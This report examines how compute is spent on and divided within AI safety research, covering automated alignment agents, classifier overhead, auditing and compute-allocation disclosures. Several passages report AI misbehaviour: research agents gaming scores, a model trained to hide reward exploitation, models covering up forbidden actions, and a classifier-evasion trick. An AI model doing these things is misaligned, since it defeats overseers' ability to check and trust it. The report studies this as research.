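Alignment training, which changes a model's behaviour, costs very little per run on small models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested methods for reducing ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, which would cost around a dollar.

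The number of runs matters more, because results vary by chance and researchers repeat the same training with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from experienced safety researchers and tested each in three training runs, for a total of 90 runs and about 45 chip-hours. Comparisons take more compute for tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model and trained its baseline version for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. If a team compared five variants on Gemma-3-27B, with three seeds each, the 15 runs would take 8,640 chip-hours and cost about $17,000.

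### Deliberately flawed models

Researchers test an auditing method by training a model with a known flaw and checking whether the method finds it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. They also trained six models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, mixed with ordinary conversations to make the flaw harder to spot. Only one of the six behaved badly on unrelated subjects. A team may therefore have to train several models to get one with a particular broad flaw.

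A more realistic flawed model takes more stages to build. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide what it was doing. They have not published how much compute this took.

Testing the auditors also takes compute. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents with natural language autoencoders identified this model's hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without them. Because success is so rare, researchers need many audits to tell whether the tool helps. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13% and 3% requires about 110 audits with the tool and 110 without it.

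### Dangerous-capability tests and long agent runs

Tests on AI agents can take a lot of compute even if nobody trains a model. The amount depends on how long each run lasts and how many runs the test needs. If an agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*.

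Those runs cost $4 an hour in the table, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to run inference for one research agent. All the costs are illustrative. An agent that writes constantly would cost more than one that spends much of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

| How often the failure occurs | Runs needed | Cost if each run takes 10 minutes | Cost if each run takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
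| 1 in 100 | 300 | $200 | $29,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $2,000 | $290,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $20,000 | $2.9 million |

These costs are for testing one model once. Comparing 50 possible fixes for a one-in-a-thousand failure would cost a lab over $14 million if each run took a day. Chen and colleagues worry about this problem in particular because they expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

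Testing for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, usually needs fewer runs, since a few successes are enough to show that a model has it. Showing that a model lacks the capability is harder. Evaluators have to give the model enough time and good enough tools for a failure to be evidence that it lacks the capability, and the time needed grows as models learn to complete longer tasks.

### Research done by AI agents

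AI agents can also do the research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in compute and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

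Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, but the $4 covers only the agents' inference. Up to five agents worked on each alignment failure for at most 48 hours, which would cost up to $960. The roughly 160 methods they tested per failure took about 80 chip-hours of training in total, which would cost $160 at $2 per chip-hour. Running the agents may therefore have cost several times as much as training the models they experimented on.

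The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their results and try again, while the people submitted ideas without testing them. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are.

Agents also need supervision, which uses more compute. In Chen and colleagues' study, one Claude monitor checked each method's code before training, and another scanned the agents' full records for cheating, which turned up in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

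Running 1,000 agents continuously for a year would cost $35 million at $4 an hour each, or $193 million at $22. That is 2% to 16% of what Anthropic's safety compute might cost per year, which is $1.2 to $1.7 billion on the illustrative figures above. A large lab could afford this if the agents' experiments stayed as small as those in these studies.

### Theory and policy

Theory and policy work need the least compute. A researcher can work out a proof about how an AI system would behave, or draft rules for reporting accidents, on an ordinary laptop. The main cost is the researcher's pay. If a researcher earning $150 an hour used a $4-an-hour AI agent all day, the agent would account for less than 3% of the combined cost. Compute becomes significant only when a theorist tests a prediction on real models or has many agents search for proofs.

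### What safeguards cost to run

The cost of safeguards depends on how much people use the models. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers that block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the cost of input and output tokens in a random sample of real Claude queries. That figure already includes the savings from building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model.

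By January 2026, Anthropic had reduced the overhead to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how the overhead changed at each step. The table applies the paper's ratios to the original 23.7%.

| System | Change in cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | — | 23.7% (Anthropic's estimate) |
| One classifier that reads both together | 50% higher | 36% (calculated) |
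| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5.4 times lower | 6.6% (calculated) |
| Probe first, larger classifier and probe for suspicious cases | 8 times lower | About 1% (Anthropic's estimate) |

The change that made the system use more compute was necessary for security because attackers had learned to disguise answers, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Such an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

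Anthropic then stopped running its most compute-intensive classifier on every conversation. A model about a third of the size checks them all and passes roughly 10% to the larger classifier. This uses about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. A newer classifier and more efficient software reduced compute use further. The small model can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal.

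The last compute saving came from interpretability research. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Claude already computes these activations to write an answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. The new system also refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one serious weakness.

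For every million H100-equivalents serving customers, the original classifiers would need another 237,000 and the new ones about 10,000. The difference is more than twice the highest illustrative figure for all of Anthropic's safety research compute, so making safeguards more efficient can free a lot of chips.

OpenAI's reported figure of up to 16% isn't directly comparable, because the company's system reasons about a written policy before judging the content. For images and Sora 2 videos, it also checks the output repeatedly during generation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that this kind of reasoning can take a lot of time and compute. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. With a reasoning model, though, a company can change the policy without training a new classifier.

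### Small models or frontier models?

Small models are good for testing methods. Researchers can plant a secret in one, see whether a tool finds it, and repeat the experiment using little compute. Some results carry over to larger models, but others don't.

| Where researchers developed the method | Where they tried it next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training on models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Improvement held for all ten failures |
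| Activation oracles on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters | A 70-billion-parameter model and Claude Haiku 3.5 | Method also worked, after new training for each model |
| Weak-to-strong training on a 4-billion-parameter model | Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems | Gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance |

The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is the most informative of these tests because only it used a lab's real training process. The method relied on the model's initial preferences between pairs of answers, and on Anthropic's production data these were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They also say their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. An earlier test showed the same weakness,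 as one of two ideas developed on chat data failed on coding, though the other worked on both mathematics and coding.

A lab can avoid the problem of transfer by experimenting on the frontier model directly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, the best of which had only about 2,400 examples. On the ten failures studied, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The dataset was tiny, but they don't say how many chips the training and testing took.

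Some questions are about a particular frontier model and can only be answered by studying that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and traced the problem to faulty training data. They also examined a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, their tool found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. A small model may not have this suspicion, or may be unable to do the task.

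This need is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can't study this ability in a model that lacks it. Anthropic's interpretability team also spends more time investigating real incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI agents. Explaining these incidents often requires knowing what was happening inside the model that caused them.

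### What researchers outside the labs can get

Outside researchers can examine the activations of open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Google DeepMind has released its autoencoders for Gemma 2, and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models, along with the code to train more. Anyone can try these on the website of Neuronpedia, which makes interpretability tools. Chen's and Wen's teams have also published the code for their research agents.

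Many research groups can afford to rent chips for experiments of this size. At $2 per chip-hour, the 250 chip-hours in the study of planning would cost $500. Governments also provide compute. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the same speed as an H100, and could do the 576 chip-hours of training for Gemma-3-27B in under seven minutes if the work could be spread over the whole machine. All of Isambard-AI would still amount to only 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource has offered academics computing time and cloud credits since 2024. Safety researchers have to compete with other scientists for both countries' resources.

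Closed models are harder to study because customers can buy answers but can't normally see the models' activations. Even experiments that need only answers can fail outside the lab. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 would sometimes give an even number when asked for an odd one if its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. They could not reproduce this through the public version of the model, apparently because the result depended on details of how the system generates text. More compute would not have solved this problem for an outside researcher.

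Some outside researchers get access to a lab through fellowships and evaluation contracts. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the natural language autoencoder while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which also supported both studies of research agents. In September 2026 Anthropic said it planned to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. These arrangements help the researchers a lab selects but don't let others check the results.

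Researchers disagree about which resource is scarcest, partly because they work on different things. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues named the cost of compute as the limit on autoencoder research outside industry. Wen and colleagues, writing about alignment research generally, say that human researchers are the bottleneck and that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They expect that as agents take over more of the experiments, the hard part will become designing tests that agents can't cheat. But most of Wen's team worked at Anthropic, where they had access to its chips and models. A university group that wants to study a frontier model's internal activity is limited by access to the model, which more chips or staff would not provide.

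## Does scarce or plentiful compute change which safety work gets done?

A shortage of compute held back some of OpenAI's more ambitious safety research in 2023 and 2024, according to people who knew the work. Evidence from 2026 more often points to shortages of people, time and access to models.

### Share, total and ratio

A lab's safety compute is its total compute multiplied by the share it gives to safety, so it can grow even while the share falls. If a lab with a million H100-equivalents quadrupled its compute and cut the safety share from 5% to 2%, its safety compute would rise from 50,000 H100-equivalents to 80,000. It would fall below 50,000 only if the share dropped below 1.25%.

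Whether 80,000 H100-equivalents for safety is an improvement depends partly on how much compute capability research gets. If capability research takes half the fleet throughout, its compute grows from 500,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio of safety compute to capability compute falls from 1:10 to 1:25.

This ratio matters because researchers want to find and fix a danger before a model arrives that is capable enough to cause serious harm, and capability research largely determines when that model arrives. Suppose the pace of capability research has an elasticity of 1/2 with respect to compute. Four times the compute would double the pace, so each new generation of models would arrive in half the time. A safety team with 1.6 times as many chips would have half as long to use them, so it could do only 80% as much computing per generation.

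| Elasticity of capability research (illustrative) | Pace with four times the compute | Safety computing per model generation, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.6 times | About the same |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 80% |
| 1 | 4 times | 40% |

The absolute amount of compute for safety research still matters when an experiment has a minimum size, since a smaller version may produce no useful results. Safety knowledge also carries over from one generation of models to the next. And a lab that gives a large share of its compute to safety can't control how quickly its competitors move.

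Larsen and Dean give an illustrative example of pacing in which capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a lab's compute and other research rises from 4% to 11%. Other research gets 2.75 times as many chips, and its ratio to capability research rises about ninefold. In Gan's economic model, moving compute from capability research to safety gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, while moving it from customers doesn't change when capabilities arrive.

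### Four accounts of how safety gets its compute

Labs might give safety research a steady share of their compute, or only what is left after serving customers and running capability research. They might instead allocate compute by deadline, so that safety work follows product releases and legal duties. Or safety research might be so short of people and ideas that extra chips would change little.

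| Account | When chips are scarce | When many new chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Steady share | Safety compute shrinks or stalls along with everything else | Safety compute grows as fast as the fleet |
| Leftovers | Safety's share falls, and managers often refuse its requests | The share recovers once other teams have enough |
| Deadlines | Tests for launches continue, and open-ended research waits | Safety compute still peaks around launches |
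| People and ideas | Safety teams hardly notice | Safety compute barely grows, so its share falls |

Other teams may never have enough compute, though. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has committed to buy. If capability research can use every chip a lab adds, safety's share of compute could keep falling as the total grows. The share would also fall if safety teams lacked people. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether safety researchers asked for more chips and didn't get them.

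### What staff have said

OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for compute. Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work backed up Jan Leike's complaint about compute. One source said the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still completed some research, including experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one.

This is good evidence against the people-and-ideas account, at least for that team, which had researchers and planned experiments but not enough chips to run them. The refused requests fit the leftovers account, but the team could also have run short with a steady share of compute, because chips were scarce in 2023 and OpenAI's other researchers probably wanted more too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet nearly quadrupled during 2024, but the team had broken up by May, so we can't know whether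 a larger fleet would have ended its shortage.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 with a different complaint. In an essay for the Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account fits the idea that deadlines decide what gets done, and more chips wouldn't have given him more time. But his job revolved around launches, so deadlines would have affected him more than someone doing long-term research.

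Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a February podcast interview that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). In November, however, he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has an obvious interest in making that claim, and neither statement shows how many chips the safety teams had.

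An older interview supports the people-and-ideas account. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that people and time were the bottlenecks in AI progress, not data or compute. But he was talking about AI progress in general, at a time when AI agents did much less of the research.

Testimony like this also comes from an unrepresentative group, because people who quit when their team can't get chips have a reason to speak publicly that safety researchers with plenty of compute don't have.

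### The shortage of early 2026 and the capacity that followed

Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If labs give safety research only the compute left over from other work, its share should have fallen then. Testing this requires figures from before and during the shortage, but Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of research compute covers only one week in July, so it can't show whether the share changed.

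Some safety research published that spring might have been just as small in scale without the compute shortage. Anthropic's study of nine AI research agents, published in April, used models of only 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two reasons for that choice: small models allow fast experiments, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supported the study, uses open-weight models for all its projects.

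Anthropic's compute supply increased in May, when it began renting Colossus 1. Safety compute would have grown in proportion if its share of the total had stayed the same, but would have barely changed if staffing was what limited safety research. The July estimate is consistent with either prediction, because Anthropic released no comparable figure for April.

Anthropic's staffing decisions are more informative. In late November it announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). By then the company probably had about twice as much compute as at the start of the year. If its safety teams had mainly lacked chips, adding these people would have left even fewer chips for each researcher, so the transfer suggests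 that the teams were short of people. However, Anthropic may have moved chips along with the people, and it may have partly wanted to take staff away from capability research.

### Groups with few resources

Outside evaluators test labs' models for dangerous abilities, usually with much less money than the labs have. Several told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that compute was making large tests of hacking skills too expensive. They also had less time, sometimes days instead of weeks, and often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. Giving evaluators free chips would not have lifted that cap, because a closed model runs on hardware the lab controls.

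Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluator METR, said all these problems arise because labs give access voluntarily. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. They also have to pay for things other than compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder hacking test would require undisclosed software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, the price of one flaw would buy 25,000 to 50,000 chip-hours.

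The deadlines account predicts this rush before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks testing just before launch is also too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. That month, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

Small projects can still produce useful tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an Anthropic Fellows project that improved the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The original method averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some of those measurements are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. The improvement came from noticing where the noise was, and the new tool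 is no harder to use.

Fellows have a lab's support, which most outside researchers lack. Outsiders also can't check whether their results hold for closed models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this problem about work by the company Goodfire, which found individual neurons in AI models easier to interpret than expected. Labs don't publish the designs of their closed models, so nobody outside the labs knows whether the same techniques would work on them.

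Groups like these have few chips, so they probably choose projects that need less compute. But they also lack access to frontier models, so their choices are weak evidence of what a lab's own safety team would do if it were short of compute.

### Does scarcity favour cheap or commercially useful work?

When chips are scarce, managers have to turn projects down, and it is easier to defend a project that needs little compute or helps a product. Anthropic's work on weapons classifiers that use less compute, for example, freed chips for customers. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to leave its more ambitious ideas untested.

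But good researchers often start with experiments that use little compute, even when they have plenty. The agents in Anthropic's April study did so when left to plan their own work, and moved on to more intensive tests only after an idea looked promising. Commercially useful work can also be good safety work. For example, reducing the cost of running a monitor helps safety because a lab will switch off a monitor that is too expensive, or use it on only a small part of the traffic.

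This reply is convincing for the early stages of research. Scarcity probably does more damage later, when a promising idea needs a test on a frontier model. The best method from the April study, for example, did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. If labs don't have the compute for many such tests, researchers will keep producing results on small models without knowing which hold for large ones.

### Does abundance help capabilities more than safety?

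Plentiful compute could reduce this problem and still leave people less safe. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments running at once, and that both speed up AI development. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most kinds of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. According to the forecast, capability research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent only about a week on the forecast and warns readers not to rely on it heavily.

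If the forecast is right, safety research would fall behind capability research as compute grows, even if its share of compute stayed the same. For example, if capability research had a compute elasticity of 1/2 and safety research 1/3, quadrupling the compute for both would make capability research twice as fast but safety research only about 1.6 times as fast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of models. He warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

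Yet stronger models are better subjects for safety research and are better at doing it. Amodei compares aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models could barely deceive anyone or act on their own. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that the difficulty of judging AI systems' work also slows the automation of capability research, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. This only partly reassures him, because the solutions could arrive after most of the time for alignment research has passed.

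These points are reasons for studying today's models with plenty of compute, not for getting the next generation sooner. Amodei himself concludes that labs should slow down and use the extra time for alignment. Plentiful compute helps safety most if a lab uses it on the models it already has, but a lab under commercial pressure has little reason to do that unless its competitors do the same.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities

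On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A shortage of compute could explain this change, but so could urgent problems, better results from newer methods, or demand from the people who run Anthropic's products.

Lindsey's reasons are urgency and tractability. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text could miss more. OpenAI has reported the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also has more real incidents to investigate, including attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text works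 well enough for Anthropic to use in production monitors, but not well enough to rely on those monitors as the main defence.

None of these reasons concerns compute, but a team's public reasons may be incomplete, so it helps to check the timing too. Lindsey writes that the priorities changed over the past year, and by May 2026 the team's page on Anthropic's website already described a move from mapping models' mechanisms to studying how real models behave. The change was under way during the chip shortage, as we would expect if scarce compute had caused it. But the team kept going in the same direction after Anthropic's compute supply had grown a great deal.

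Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how the team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly, with tests to measure its progress. The team had previously published negative results on the practical use of sparse autoencoders.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested, where a very simple method worked and ambitious reverse engineering had not. He also said this kind of research had needed more capable models.

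Google mostly uses its own chips, so a similar change at both companies makes it less likely that the cause was specific to Anthropic's supply. An industry-wide shortage could still have affected both companies, or one team could have influenced the other.

The new work doesn't obviously use less compute either. Natural language autoencoders need much more compute than activation oracles, so a team trying to save compute would have had good reason to avoid them. But breaking a whole frontier model into understandable parts might have required far more.

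Urgency and tractability explain the change better than a chip shortage does. Product needs probably contributed, because some of the team's tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Investigating real incidents is also consistent with deadlines driving the change, since a company has to explain an attack by its own model soon after it happens.

### Are AI agents turning a shortage of people into a shortage of compute?

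More compute can replace people in some safety work, mostly tasks where a computer can score the result. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system at least as good as all of them together at getting past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September on the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but if it is right, more chips can now do this work, which previously required more people.

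The April study suggests that agents might also make up for poor judgement by trying so many ideas that they find some an experienced researcher would have picked at the start. But more agents don't automatically bring more ideas. When Anthropic's researchers stopped giving each agent a different starting point, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

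Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less clear-cut. Its agents cheated even on this problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so it ignored the weaker model that was meant to be the teacher and told the stronger model to pick that answer. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the alignment failures and how to measure them before the agents started.

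Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He wrote in March that AI was unlikely to replace human judgement on this within 18 months, and that senior researchers with good judgement would become more valuable as experiments became cheaper. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. If that assumption is wrong, a plan to do most alignment work in a few months with very capable agents could fail, however many chips the lab has.

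A lab could run out of researchers' time to check agents' work before it runs out of compute. As a rough example, a lab might have 100 researchers who each spend 2,000 hours a year checking, and $1.2 billion a year for safety compute, the lowest of the illustrative figures for Anthropic. At the April study's cost of $22 per agent-hour, that budget would pay for about 55 million agent-hours, or roughly 270 for every hour of checking. If a researcher can check fewer than 270 agent-hours of work in an hour, researchers' time limits the lab more than compute does.

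That price comes from experiments on very small models. If experiments on larger models cost $220 an hour, the threshold would fall to about 27 hours, and a lab with the same staff would be much more likely to run short of chips.

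## Can outsiders check how a lab divides its compute?

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a frontier lab has, but they depend on the lab to tell them how it divides that compute. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 forecasts, proposed that labs regularly publish the split in "verified compute allocation disclosures" and let independent auditors check it.

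Verified reports of how a lab divides its compute are mainly meant to support agreements to slow AI development. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any such agreement would need them, because a lab could otherwise break it by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same reports would also give outsiders a rough idea of how much compute goes to safety research.

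### From job logs to a published split

Larsen and Dean start with a log of every job that runs on a lab's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the owner or account. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data, and entries for inference jobs include the model and the number of tokens. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry identifies the agent. Without this record, it would be hard to tell whose work a job belonged to when many agents are running. About 30,000 were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

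The lab then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose a lab has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s, and its safety researchers use 10,000 of the H100s. Those researchers have 10% of the chips but about 6% of the computing power, because each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s. If labs published raw chip-hours, they could make their safety share look larger by giving safety researchers the oldest chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each lab publish its conversion ratios.

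Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers separate research that improves capabilities from research that doesn't. The lab also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The table shows Larsen and Dean's example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than data from a real lab.

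| Use of compute | Share of the total (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the lab later trains on the results | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Larsen and Dean add the 2% to capability research, for a total of 66%, because those conversations help train new models. "Other research" is only a rough guide to safety compute because it leaves out safety work that also makes models more capable and could include research that has little to do with safety.

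### What an auditor would have to test

Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the published split and checking that the lab isn't using any other compute.

An auditor could check the logged compute by reclassifying a random sample of jobs. 박정환 describes a similar check for Anthropic's own figures, in which the company would publish its category definitions and someone would rerun its classifier on a random sample.

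Larsen and Dean also want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects that the lab doesn't classify as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute reported as outside capability research really went to it, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. The chance would be 79% if the true figure was 5%, and 26% if it was 1%. Readers would still have to recognise from the lab's description that the project was capability research.

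In the example, though, other research takes only 4% of the lab's compute, so misfiled projects there could add little to the 64%. A lab could hide more research by labelling the compute it used as idle or as serving customers. False claims about idle chips should be fairly easy to catch, because busy chips draw much more power.

Undeclared compute is harder to find, because outside estimates of a lab's total are too rough to reveal it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the median to 25% above it, so 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, about 6% of the fleet, could easily go unnoticed. A better check would be for an auditor to compare the log with invoices and ask the suppliers to confirm them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips.

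Better tools might eventually make audits less dependent on a lab's paperwork. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding verification research through the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation (IFP). David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. But the overview concerns treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat. An auditor who can read a lab's code and question its staff may not need such advanced tools.

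### How large would the errors be?

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because a lab under a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They worry most about compute held outside the company and about capability research that the lab labels as something else. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, for example if each team describes its borderline projects in the most convenient way. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could hide work from the executives.

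Larsen and Dean estimate that stronger auditing could limit error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to evade the rules. This figure is their judgement of how well extra measures would work in a system that doesn't exist yet, and no one has tested it in a trial. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

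A 6% error would matter far more for safety research's share of compute than for capability research's. If the error is 6% of all the lab's compute, it is larger than the entire "other research" category in the example. If it is 6% of the capability figure, it is 3.8% of all compute, which is nearly as large as that category. An audit with this error could confirm that a lab had cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 20%, but might not distinguish a lab that gives safety research 4% from one that gives it 1%.

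Penalties could make the figures more reliable. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would check the figures carefully themselves if they could be punished for a false report.

### Which work counts as capability research?

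Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running inference to support any of these.

Westover and Sheffield think a limit on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially, and that experts should agree in most cases on how to classify an activity. A rule that counted everything a lab does would meet both requirements, but they prefer to exempt some work, including narrow safety activities and narrow product development, so that labs can use their remaining compute for safety and keep giving outsiders access to their models. They think outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

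They still count work as capability research when its classification is in doubt. If a project is wrongly restricted, the lab loses some useful research, whereas a loophole could let the lab move a large part of its capability research out of the count.

The next table applies Larsen and Dean's rule to some hard cases. The last column is an interpretation, and reasonable auditors might disagree with parts of it.

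| Work | Why it is hard to classify | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on people's ratings of its answers | It can make the model both safer and more useful | Capability research |
| Testing a model's hacking skills | The test can reveal a danger or measure progress | Other research, unless the results guide capability training |
| Tracing strange behaviour to faulty training data | Correcting the data may also improve the model | Capability research, if the lab uses the correction |
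| Making a misuse monitor need less compute | It frees chips that the lab could use for training | Other research, though the indirect benefit makes this doubtful |
| Running coding agents for several teams | The same agents help with safety and capability projects | Depends on the project each agent is working on |

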